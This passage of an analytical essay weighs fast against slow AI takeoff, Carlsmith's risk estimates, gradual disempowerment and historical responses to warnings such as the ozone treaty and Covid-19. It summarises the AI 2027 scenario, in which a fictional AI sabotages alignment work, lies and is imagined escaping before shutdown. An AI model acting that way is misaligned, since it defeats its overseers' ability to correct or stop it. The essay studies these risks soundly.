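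Carlsmith quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel for the opposite view. Garfinkel argued in 2020 that if progress is gradual, people should notice a real problem well before it becomes catastrophic, and presumably won't plough ahead with systems that keep failing in horrible, confusing ways. This is plausible as long as people can see the failures. If the failures disappear from view, the argument is much weaker, and even an attentive government might be reassured.

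Carlsmith put the risk of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 percent. He multiplied the probabilities of six claims, estimating each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

| Claim about the period to 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers can build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
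| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Unsafe systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The power-seeking grows until nearly all people permanently lose power | 40% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Beliefs about institutions matter most in the fourth and fifth rows. Carlsmith expects a good number of warning shots before any trillion-dollar disaster, so people would have to respond badly to them for the disaster to happen. Even after damage on that scale, he gives people a 60 percent chance of preventing a complete AI takeover. But much of his optimism comes from his uncertainty about the first three claims. If those were certain, the remaining three would give a risk of about 25 percent.

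In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. He had always called the number unstable. It was roughly 1 percent when he used low values for all six probabilities and roughly 40 percent when he used high ones. At 5 or 10 percent he still thought catastrophe unlikely by 2070, so he was not a slow-takeoff pessimist, though he provided much of the argument for that position.

### Losing influence without an alarm

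An AI catastrophe may not require any AI system to disobey. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which each system can do what its owner asks while people as a whole lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state.

They think these institutions serve people partly because of votes and consumer choices, but more because the institutions can't run without people. Workers receive about 60 percent of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of it. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and any of these can refuse to cooperate. If AI can do the same work better and more cheaply, people lose this leverage even if nobody tries to take it away.

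A government that watched wages for signs of trouble might see good news at first. In one simplified model in the paper, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

Suppose the government later notices that workers' share of income is falling, so it taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can now afford food and housing, but they depend on a government that gets its money from AI companies and no longer needs its citizens to be productive. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them. If voters then demand more power over the government, whoever controls the AI that shapes culture and opinion has more to gain by influencing them.

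Kulveit and colleagues expect some people to notice all this but doubt that they could coordinate to stop it. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and changing public opinion. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose out to one that doesn't, and countries face the same pressure in war and diplomacy.

This argument applies even to competent institutions, because it explains how they could stop working for the public. In the earlier risk model, the chance that institutions act on a warning was fixed. Here the takeoff itself lowers that chance. A government that could act in the first year might not be able to in the tenth, so it would have to act early, on evidence that isn't frightening yet. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, for example, what share of major company decisions AI makes, but they admit that nobody has a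 concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that the feedback in such scenarios only makes things worse. In them, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although past technologies have met plenty of it. The paper adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A rumour that a bank will fail can make depositors withdraw their money and bring the bank down. Similarly, a widespread fear of losing control to AI could start a political fight long before anyone has lost control.

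That is a good reason to doubt that people will gradually lose power without resisting. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they may underestimate how early and how fiercely people would resist. The objection is less reassuring about overall risk, because it implies conflict, possibly on a large scale, and governments in a serious conflict may not manage AI well.

### Who holds both beliefs

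Not everyone who has made part of this case is a slow-takeoff pessimist. Christiano has written some of the best-known stories of how a slow takeoff could go wrong, but someone can describe a slow catastrophe in detail without thinking it likely.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in August 2025, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent. Doom here means the destruction of much of what humanity values. He thinks people could lose control of the future even if every AI faithfully follows its operator's goals.

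Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, expects AI to automate one industry after another until the automated industries form an economy that can sustain itself without people. Humanity would then die out through pollution, exhausted resources, war or some combination of these. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he gives a 44 percent probability to this happening between 2030 and 2040, with the last survivors dying in the decade after. He separately gives a 35 percent probability to extinction through a loss of control.

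Duvenaud and Critch hold views close to slow-takeoff pessimism, but their forecasts are about how AI displaces people rather than how fast it improves. AI could become far more capable within a few months and still take ten years to displace everyone. Someone can therefore expect gradual disempowerment without expecting a slow takeoff.

Critch expects extinction because he thinks an increasingly powerful group of people will be okay with an economy that has no place for humans. This also differs from the usual complaint about institutions, since better warnings won't help much if some of the people in a position to act don't want to prevent the outcome. He proposes strengthening industries that look after people, such as health care, so that large businesses have a commercial interest in keeping humans alive. A reader of *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI*, a version of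 the same essay, asked how those industries could keep favourable rules once people had no economic, political or military power to enforce them. That is a serious difficulty, and any government that waited too long would face it too.

### What engineers and institutions can learn on the way

The best reply to the pessimists builds on the usual argument for a slow takeoff, which is that it gives engineers and officials time to practise on weaker systems. A small change to a system they already understand is less likely than a large one to produce something completely unexpected. If the change does go wrong, they can compare the new system with the old one to look for the cause.

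Small steps don't reduce the risk by themselves. A hundred steps that each carry a 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe have a total risk of about 39 percent, nearly the same as one leap with a 40 percent risk. If engineers learn enough from each step to make the next one 5 percent less risky, the total falls to about 9 percent. As in Gan's model of a pause, the outcome depends largely on how fast people learn.

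Institutions can learn too. Carlsmith thinks a serious incident could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, and that a frightening enough one could bring worldwide bans that would have seemed impossible beforehand. After several nuclear accidents, countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power, perhaps too much, which shows that people don't get used to every danger. People would also have better tools than they do today, including other AI systems, for monitoring and containing dangerous AI.

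This reply is strongest against the worry about habituation, because people who have dealt with real faults are less likely to become complacent. A slow takeoff also gives governments time to write the rules that would restrain competition. The reply is weaker against hidden faults, because engineers learn only from the mistakes they find, and what they learn from weak systems may not apply to much stronger ones.

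The lessons may also go out of date. AI could cause mass unemployment and political unrest years before it could take over, and laws written in calmer times might no longer work. An agency that had spent five years learning to inspect three large laboratories would have to start again if three hundred small companies could build the same systems.

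## Why some who expect a fast takeoff are optimistic

The sleepwalk bias argument gives little reason for optimism about a fast takeoff, since Schubert made an exception for sudden catastrophes. Someone who expects the takeoff to last a few months and go well has to explain either how people will do in months what the usual argument assumes they have years to do, or why they won't need to.

### A danger with a clear threshold

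People may find a sudden danger easier to stop than a gradual one, because they know when they have to decide. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They concluded that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started". Decades later, some people feared that a new particle collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, could destroy the Earth. Scientists investigated this fear too and found "no basis for any conceivable threat", and the collider went ahead, as the atomic test had.

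In each case everybody knew which project carried the risk and what switch would set it off. If a fast takeoff had a threshold like that, and somebody could clearly explain why crossing it was dangerous, people might well stop the project. A slow takeoff may have no such threshold. Suppose a safety board blocks any step with more than a 1 percent risk of catastrophe. In the earlier comparison between one big leap and a hundred small steps, the board would block the leap, which carries a 40 percent risk, but approve each small step, at 0.5 percent, although together the steps are nearly as dangerous.

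The two precedents are weaker than they look. Both investigations had reassuring results, so we don't know whether either project would have stopped after an alarming one. "Likely" also leaves an uncomfortable amount of doubt when the danger is burning the atmosphere. And the physicists could calculate their answer from physics they largely understood, but there is no such calculation for whether a new AI system will turn against its developers.

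Officials would also have to say in advance where the threshold for AI lies. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked 25 researchers about "red lines", limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments. The researchers disagreed about whether such lines would work. One forecaster said that the more concrete a line is, the less it has to do with the danger people worry about. For example, a government could forbid any AI that passes a certain coding test, but a harmless system might pass it and a dangerous one might fail. Another researcher thought that a line could be drawn either so early that it blocked useful work or too late to help.

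### Only a few developers to control

A fast takeoff gives rivals little time to catch up. If the leading company is six months ahead and the takeoff lasts ten years, its rivals will build nearly everything it builds while the takeoff is still going on. If the takeoff lasts four months, it may end before any of them catches up. A government would then have to control only one company, or a handful. The chance that at least one company will use a dangerous system is also much lower with so few, as the earlier comparison of five companies with fifty showed.

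Relying on one company is risky, though, because it depends on that company's skill, and outsiders may not know that they have begun to rely on it. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected that only the AI companies themselves would use systems that can do AI research, and just a fifth expected a public release.

The leader's head start may also be much shorter than six months. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a takeoff in which two American rivals are a month behind the leader. The group assumed a small gap because several companies were close to the lead when it wrote the scenario.

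Even a few companies can fail to stop, as the two developers in the earlier racing example did. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, July 2026) reported on a petition whose signatories included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down alone. An agreement among four companies is easier to negotiate and monitor than one among forty, but somebody still has to bring it about.

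### Governments that wake up

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *Existential Risk and Growth*, expects governments to intervene once they understand what is at stake. In *Want to win the AGI race?* (2023), he argued that society cares a great deal about safety. He predicted that the response to AGI would be like the one to Covid-19, probably messy but intense. He thought that in many cases people would not let a company deploy its AGI until they were quite confident that it wouldn't destroy the world.

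If he is right, a company that wants to win the race has a selfish reason to solve alignment, because it can't deploy its system until it does. This would change the payoffs in the racing example, where the developer that cut corners took most of the market. But the public could veto only deployment. During a fast takeoff, a company might be using its most dangerous system internally to build the next one, and it would not have to convince anyone outside the company.

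In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) made the bolder prediction that the US government would step in as the race intensified and have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no startup could handle superintelligence. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he also expected the American and Chinese governments to devote massive resources to winning.

Governments have mobilised on this scale before. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* repeats Leopold Aschenbrenner's figure that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme each cost 0.4 percent of American GDP at their peak, or about $100 billion a year today. The magazine also points out that he both predicts such a project for AGI and wants one. He has a financial interest too, since he founded an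 investment firm focused on AGI, according to his biography at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024). A commission that advises the US Congress on China has also formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) favours government involvement as well, but warns that setting up and securing such a project would not be easy.

So far Aschenbrenner has been better at predicting technology than politics. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) checked his forecasts in May 2026 and found most of the technical ones on course. Most of what he wanted from politics had not happened. The leading AI companies had not merged their efforts, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, the democracies had not formed a coalition, and export controls had loosened. But some of his deadlines are still a year or more away. And by July, according to Axios, OpenAI's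 chief executive, Sam Altman, was telling reporters that he had discussed with White House officials the "need" to slow AI development.

A government that mobilises may also make matters worse, because a state that sees superintelligence as a weapon will want to build it first. *Against Aschenbrenner* draws on Nathan Sears's research into why states failed to remove the existential threats of the twentieth century. Sears argued that states usually treated these threats as matters of national security, to be met with military force and deterrence, when they could have treated them as dangers to humanity as a whole.

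In the earlier formula, the well-prepared optimist put the risk in a fast takeoff at about 25 percent. If half the actions this person expects turn out to be attempts to win the race, the risk rises to about 37 percent, not counting any danger the racing itself adds.

Governments might do better at something simpler, such as a ban. *Response to Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* argues that they ban things all the time, in areas far less dangerous than AGI. A ban requires a yes-or-no decision, whereas Aschenbrenner's plan requires a bureaucracy to find and approve the right answers to a long list of technical problems within weeks or months. This seems a fair account of what governments are good at, but a ban would work only if it were in force before the takeoff began. The argument therefore gives more reason to hope that a fast takeoff never happens than to be calm about one already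 under way.

### Preparing before the takeoff

A fast takeoff may leave enough time to use existing institutions, even though it leaves no time to build new ones. Suppose a government needs a year to pass a law and hire inspectors, then a month to examine a suspicious system and order its developer to stop. In a three-month takeoff, a government that starts from nothing when the takeoff begins will finish ten months too late, but one that already has the law and inspectors will finish with two months to spare.

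Almost all the researchers in the study by Field and colleagues favoured measures to make AI companies more transparent. Some suggested requiring companies to report their progress in automating AI research and to let outsiders see which systems they use internally. A government can require these disclosures before deciding where the dangerous threshold lies, and it would later know which company to contact.

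This kind of optimism requires more of institutions than the usual argument for a slow takeoff does. Schubert and Barnett expect people to act on dangers they can see, while someone who relies on preparation expects them to spend money and political effort on a danger that hasn't yet appeared. That expectation is least reasonable in the basement scenario. It is more reasonable if AI advances slowly for years and only then speeds up, because weaker systems could frighten people into preparing.

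### If alignment is easy

A person who thinks alignment is easy can expect a fast takeoff and still be optimistic without much confidence in institutions. On this view, AI systems will mostly do what people ask, and failures will resemble misunderstood instructions that somebody quickly corrects. People could then ask the systems for help with any remaining dangers. Researchers at large companies will probably be the first to build AGI, and if they have an alignment method that works, they have good reason to use it even if the government is incompetent.

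One institutional problem remains, because an AI that obeys its owner perfectly gives that owner a great deal of power. If a few executives or officials controlled the only superintelligence, everyone else would depend on those few people to restrain themselves, or on rules that someone had imposed on them in time.

The earlier test for pessimists can be reversed for optimists. Someone whose optimism depends on institutions should become much more worried on hearing that governments will do nothing.

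### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) has two endings, one of which is the most detailed story of a fast takeoff that goes well. By March 2027 in the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has an AI that can do the work of its best programmers. By September a successor, Agent-4, is making a year's worth of ordinary progress in AI research every week. DeepCent, OpenBrain's Chinese rival, is two months behind.

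OpenBrain's safety team then finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. It does better on some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to its workings, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage that work. Probes of its internal activity also suggest it often thinks about deception and takeover. None of this is proof, and the company's leaders are reluctant to give up their lead.

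In the "race" ending, development continues, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and it kills nearly everyone in 2030. The "slowdown" ending starts from the same evidence and depends on the decisions that follow.

| Date in the story | Who decides | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | An insider | Leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times* |
| October 2027 | The White House | Sets up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives |
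| October 2027 | The committee | Votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess |
| October 2027 | OpenBrain | Locks the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate |
| October 2027 | OpenBrain | Brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers |
| October 2027 | OpenBrain | Shuts down Agent-4 after isolated copies tell contradictory lies |
| October 2027 | OpenBrain | Trains Safer-1, a weaker AI that reasons in English its developers can read |
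| November 2027 | The President | Uses emergency powers to shut down five rival projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain |
| November 2027 | The committee | Requires full approval for changes to the AI's goals, and lets every member read its logs |
| March 2028 | The committee | Gives both main parties equal access to the AI's advice during the election |
| July 2028 | The US and China | Agree to replace their chips with ones that can run only AI that obeys their treaty |

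Ten decisions follow the leak. If each were 80 percent likely to go the right way, independently of the others, the chance of all ten doing so would be about 11 percent. At 95 percent each, it would be about 60 percent. The real chance could be higher, because a committee that makes one of these decisions well is more likely to make the next well, and people might recover from a mistake. But some decisions are close. The committee would have split evenly in October if one member had switched sides.

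Preparation helps in the story. White House officials had planned the November takeover of computing power before the crisis, though with China in mind. The takeover raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent, which lets the company recover after setting itself back. Officials had also agreed on an emergency shutdown system for data centres, but were unsure what else a plan for a rogue AI should include.

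In the story, OpenBrain is already updating its AI every day by January 2027, so nobody faces a single decision about whether to switch on something dangerous, as people did at the first atomic test. The crisis begins instead when a newspaper publishes a memo.

Together, these decisions delay superintelligence by only four months compared with the race ending, to April 2028. That is enough only because by January researchers have found a training method that gives an AI the intended goals, with AI systems doing most of the work. If finding it had taken two years, the same decisions might have ended in disaster. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that the ending makes optimistic technical assumptions, and that they offer it as a forecast of how things could go well, not as a plan.

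The institutions in the story are not especially wise, either. One project gets alignment right just in time, and much of what else goes well is luck. The President rejects a compromise with China in February 2028 and tries to win outright. China's leaders suspect that their own AI is misaligned, persuade themselves that a quick fix has worked, and lose their country when the AI betrays them. The scenario leaves open whether the Oversight Committee ever gives up its power.

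### Two opposite criticisms

In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, one of the institute's researchers, giving a personal view, praises the scenario but finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in this ending. The researcher doubts that an American or Chinese leader would take misalignment so seriously. Leaders are used to managing people, so they would probably ask for better oversight of the AI they had and wouldn't see a need to build a different kind of mind. There would be many alarms, all ambiguous enough for people in power to learn to ignore them. After the leak in the story, 20 percent of Americans call AI the country's most important problem, which the researcher takes to mean that most people still aren't taking it seriously.

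Someone with this view also expects less cooperation. If one of two competing countries went back to a weaker AI system, the other would overtake it. If both paused, people who wanted to carry on would take their AI systems abroad. Only a worldwide halt seems likely to work, and that would be extremely hard to achieve.

One objection is that even a wise committee could vote too late. Agent-4 could have read *AI 2027*, foreseen that a committee might shut it down, and escaped from its data centre beforehand. The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, returns to the shutdown. In a comment, a reader pointed out two of the scenario's assumptions, that Agent-4 resists and that the US government acts competently.

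Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes nearly the opposite complaint in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He argues that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. Yet in the same scenario, cancer and ageing are cured by 2029. He is mainly criticising the race ending, in which the AI kills people with engineered diseases.

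He roughly estimates that better air filtering could cut the spread of airborne diseases fourfold, immediate testing threefold, and even a crude boost to people's immune systems by a further factor of 1.5. Together these would cut the spread by a factor of 18, so a disease that each patient would normally pass on to 15 others would reach fewer than one, on average, and die out. He doesn't claim that people would win such a war easily, but an AI that already had a powerful position might not attack if it thought the attack could partly fail.

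Buterin's defences work only if the AI can't control local security forces, hack every country's systems at once, or persuade people that they don't need protection. They also require the defenders' AI to be nearly as good as the attacker's. If research runs at fifty times its ordinary speed, a rival two months behind is missing more than eight years of research at the ordinary pace. His argument therefore helps less if takeoff is faster, and he writes that it becomes more compelling if AI takes longer to arrive. He would prefer superintelligence to come in ten years rather than three, and would prefer thirty years to either.

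If he is right, survival would depend less on ten good decisions by one company and one government than on thousands of smaller ones, such as whether cities install air filters and whether officials use AI advisers that are loyal to them. This still requires competent institutions, but a single bad vote would be less likely to cause a catastrophe. The November takeover of computing power would also look dangerous, because it leaves everyone relying on one AI that may turn out to be misaligned.

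### How common this optimism is

Interviews by Field and colleagues suggest that optimism about a fast takeoff is uncommon. In August and September 2025 they spoke to 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere about AI that automates AI research, the usual route to a fast takeoff. Twenty of them called this one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 17 of the transcripts, Field and colleagues found a fear of what they call "adaptation lag", in which AI develops faster than people can understand or control it, and regulators and other institutions fall behind.

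The numbers are only a rough guide. The sample wasn't random, only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and a single researcher decided which transcripts expressed the fear. The other eight people may have shared the fear without mentioning it.

Many of the calmer participants were calm because they expected slow progress, which is the more usual combination of views. Sixteen transcripts contain doubts, on technical grounds, that AI progress will become explosive, and one researcher at a leading company expected change to be much more gradual than people imagine. In seven transcripts, participants came closer to trusting the state. They suggested that governments might step in if a company tried to keep such powerful systems to itself, and one said that "the FBI would raid them".

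Few people seem to expect a fast takeoff and also think catastrophe is unlikely because institutions will respond well. Aschenbrenner comes closest, since he thinks alignment is solvable and the government will mobilise. But he also writes that things "could very easily go off the rails during a rapid intelligence explosion". Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his view that there was "no crack team coming to handle this", and that perhaps a few hundred people in the world understood what was about to happen. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), he complained that far fewer people were working on alignment than outsiders might think.

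The group behind *AI 2027* doesn't share this optimism either. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group, the AI Futures Project, was proposing to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. In the scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues write that OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be aiming for something like the slowdown ending. If so, this kind of optimism may be more common among people who run AI companies than among forecasters, although a company can aim for an outcome without thinking it likely.

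## What past disasters show about acting on warnings

Schubert and Yudkowsky both use history to show how institutions respond to danger. The repair of the ozone layer is one of the best examples for the hopeful view that institutions act on warnings, while writers on AI risk have used Covid-19 to argue both for and against that view.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Manufacturers had used CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans since the 1930s. CFCs had seemed safe because they react with almost nothing near the ground, but they last long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone repeatedly, as dpa-AFX's *2026 Ozone Hole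 Seventh Largest By Area* (2026) explains.

Nobody had yet measured any damage to the ozone layer when the World Meteorological Organization issued its first global statement on the risk in 1975 (WMO, 2025), or when the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. Manufacturers resisted further limits, and other uses of CFCs kept growing. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but not to any cuts.

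Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning dramatically every spring. Models had predicted a loss of a few percent over many decades, but NASA's satellites now showed a hole the size of a continent. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while researchers were still flying over Antarctica to collect the measurements that would settle whether CFCs had caused the hole. The treaty at first only required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Governments later tightened it into a near-total ban, and every country has ratified it.

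The hole kept getting deeper because CFCs stay in the air for decades. The lowest Antarctic reading fell from 194 Dobson units (a measure of the ozone overhead) in 1979, when the satellite series began, to 73 in 1994, seven years after the treaty. The harmful chemicals peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their earlier level, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. In 2022 scientists expected the Antarctic ozone layer to recover by about 2066. More recent estimates, such as the one in ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), put recovery in the 2070s, about a century after the first warning. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) says that space debris and leaks of chemicals that factories still use as raw materials could delay recovery by up to ten years.

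Nobody can judge the treaty from a single year's ozone hole. NOAA (2026), the US weather and ocean agency, ranked the 2026 hole as the seventh largest in 48 years, while the 2025 hole was among the smallest since 1992. Its scientists attributed the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong ring of wind around Antarctica, which traps cold air. They estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the chemicals had remained at their 2000 peak. For most averted disasters, historians have no comparably good estimate of what would have happened if people had done less.

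The treaty's benefits were also unusually large relative to its costs. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that it would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits worth over $3.5 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from cancer. Even if no other country had joined, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. The largest economy therefore gained by cutting CFCs whatever other countries did, whereas each developer in the earlier racing example gained by racing whatever its rival did. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and rich countries later paid poorer ones to switch. DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, could expect to sell the substitutes.

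Schubert can point out that people solved the problem, and that they agreed on cuts before they had proof. A pessimist can answer that they took thirteen years to agree, and that binding worldwide cuts came only after the damage was visible from space.

### Covid-19

People had even more warning of a pandemic. Lauer's *What can we learn from previous pandemics* calls Covid-19 the most foreshadowed global catastrophe in recent history. Experts had warned for years about this kind of virus. A related one had caused the SARS outbreak of 2003, which health officials contained by isolating patients and tracing their contacts.

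China reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019 and locked down Wuhan on 23 January. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency a week later and was still recommending containment into February, according to an interview in Berggruen Institute's *Unprepared*. Most Western governments used these weeks badly. Italy locked down on 9 March and Britain on 23 March. Axios' *We keep underestimating the coronavirus* (2020) described how the United States reacted late on testing, then on medical supplies, then on stay-at-home orders. Social Science Space's *Emergencies* (2020) quotes Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, who called the delays "the greatest science policy failure in a generation".

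Small delays mattered because Covid infections grew exponentially. If infections double every three days, a government that waits another week faces about five times as many. Britain's official inquiry later cited modelling that suggested locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England, nearly half of those in the first wave.

Governments then closed schools, shops and borders, and billions of people stayed at home. Vaccine developers moved faster than ever before. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days after Chinese researchers published the virus's genome in January, partly because scientists had spent years working on related viruses. Britain began vaccinating the public in December. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) estimated that vaccines prevented almost 20 million deaths in their first year. Even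 so, the WHO estimates that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have in normal times.

### Two lessons for AI from one pandemic

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, gave the pessimistic interpretation in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). A slow takeoff should let people learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree in time that there is a problem. She argued that the pandemic had offered all three opportunities and that most of the world's institutions had wasted them. Health officials had learned from SARS, but some of those lessons didn't apply because people could spread the new virus without symptoms. Governments had at least a month to buy protective equipment and prepare tests. Doing so would have been cheap, but most didn't. As late as March, people were still dismissing the virus as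 "just like the flu", and anyone who wanted early action risked looking hysterical.

She concluded that a slow takeoff may not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improve before general AI arrives. Covid-19 was also an easier test than AI in one respect, because everybody already knew what a pandemic was.

The generalisation to most of the world has some informative exceptions. After a frightening outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, in 2015, South Korea changed its rules so that companies could get new tests approved quickly in an emergency. It was testing on a large scale within weeks of its first Covid-19 case. Britain delayed its response to the Alpha variant because ministers didn't want to cancel Christmas, but governments generally reacted faster to Omicron a year later. This improvement gave Krakovna some hope that smaller AI disasters could teach institutions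 to respond better, at least to warnings that resemble earlier ones.

In June 2020, Sammy Martin drew nearly the opposite lesson in *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (existential risks). He agreed that governments had planned badly, as he and many others had expected, but he was surprised by how strongly people reacted once the danger was close. At the beginning of March, one forecaster in his circle had expected between 190 and 760 million deaths. Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2011 debate, had doubted that other governments could suppress the virus by copying only parts of China's policy, but countries from New Zealand to Germany did so for a time. British government advisers had been nearly certain that people wouldn't obey a strict lockdown, but more people complied than expected.

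Martin named this the "Morituri Nolumus Mori" effect, joke Latin for "we who are about to die don't want to". People have a strong short-term aversion to danger, which fades when the threat recedes. He thought it explained why R, the average number of people each patient infects, stayed so close to 1 in the United States. People stayed at home when cases rose and went out again when cases fell. This feedback stops explosive growth, but with R at 1 about as many people keep falling ill every week as before, and a government has to plan if it wants to do better.

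The strength of the reaction is also limited. European lockdowns cut R from about 3 to about 0.7. The same proportional cut would have quickly ended an outbreak with an R of 1.5, but an outbreak with an R of 8 would still have had an R of nearly 1.9 and kept growing fast. In Martin's version of a slow takeoff, people ignore years of small disasters, then panic for no obvious reason and ban AI development just before the crisis, or just too late.

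Martin's evidence has weaknesses. Early data exaggerated how many patients would need hospital care, so fewer people would have died than the pessimists expected even if the reaction had been weaker. He argued that this couldn't explain the mistaken forecasts of how many people would catch the virus. He also collected these forecasts afterwards, mostly from people he already followed, and said he hadn't made a real prediction himself. Good forecasters at the time expected fewer than 10 million deaths. The WHO's later estimate is higher than that, but far below 190 million.

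The most important objection for AI came from a reader, who said that staying at home protected the person who did it as well as other people. People only had to notice that they were in danger, not cooperate or make a sacrifice for strangers. An AI company that stops work does not protect itself in the same way if its rivals carry on.

Krakovna and Martin therefore agree about most of the facts, but she compares the response with what governments could easily have done, while he compares it with what pessimists had predicted. The years before 2020, when governments neglected to prepare, resemble a slow AI takeoff, and the response in early 2020 resembles a takeoff that lasts months. This comparison is discouraging for people who count on a long warning, and slightly less so for people who expect little warning.

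*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a forum post written later in the pandemic, suggests that the response would be middling, with neither a ban on AGI nor total neglect. A reader replied that a middling response could still end in extinction. Whether it would depends on how hard the problem is, and nobody can learn that from a pandemic.

### Five shorter cases

Schubert and his critics also argue about the year 2000 computer bug, climate change, the First World War and the financial crisis of 2008. People who want AI researchers to restrain themselves often cite a fifth case, the Asilomar conference of February 1975. Geneticists had paused some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, and about 140 people met in California to agree on safety rules.

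| Case | Who saw the danger | How long before | What people did | Was it enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 bug | Programmers | Decades, with wide alarm from the mid-1990s | Checked and repaired software around the world | Yes, though critics say much of the work was unnecessary |
| Climate change | Scientists, who mostly agreed by the 1980s | Decades | Signed treaties in 1992, 1997 and 2015, and subsidised clean energy | Not so far |
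| July 1914 | Diplomats, including Britain's foreign secretary | About five weeks | Offered mediation while armies mobilised | No |
| 2008 financial crisis | A few economists and investors | Two or three years | Little beforehand, then huge rescues of banks | Not to prevent the crisis, though the rescues probably limited it |
| Asilomar | The geneticists themselves | Before any known accident | Paused some experiments, then adopted safety rules | Probably, though the danger now looks smaller than they feared |

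The year 2000 bug arose because many programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Estimates of what the world spent on repairs start at about $300 billion. Very little went wrong when the date changed, and people have argued ever since about whether the money was well spent.

Sceptics of the year 2000 computer repairs point to countries such as Italy and South Korea, which did far less than the United States or Britain and had few serious problems. They think organisations could have repaired their essential systems and fixed the rest as they failed. Defenders reply that these countries also relied less on old computer systems and benefited from software that suppliers had already corrected elsewhere. Some faults that slipped through were serious. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant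 women. A good part of the money was probably wasted, but the repairs probably also prevented real harm, which would make them an example of people acting in time.

### What separates the successes from the failures

The next table shows how all seven cases score on Schubert's five conditions for sleepwalking. The scores are rough judgments, and a historian of any one case could dispute some of them.

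| Case | Too fast | Uncertain or hard to see | Not pressing | Conflict or free-riding | Harder than expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | No | Until 1985 | Until 1985 | Partly | No | Success |
| Year 2000 bug | No | Partly | No | No | No | Success |
| Asilomar | No | Yes | No | No | No | Probable success |
| Covid-19 | Partly | At first | At first | Partly | Yes | Mixed |
| Climate change | No | At first | Yes | Yes | Partly | Failing so far |
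| July 1914 | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No | Failure |
| 2008 crisis | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Failure |

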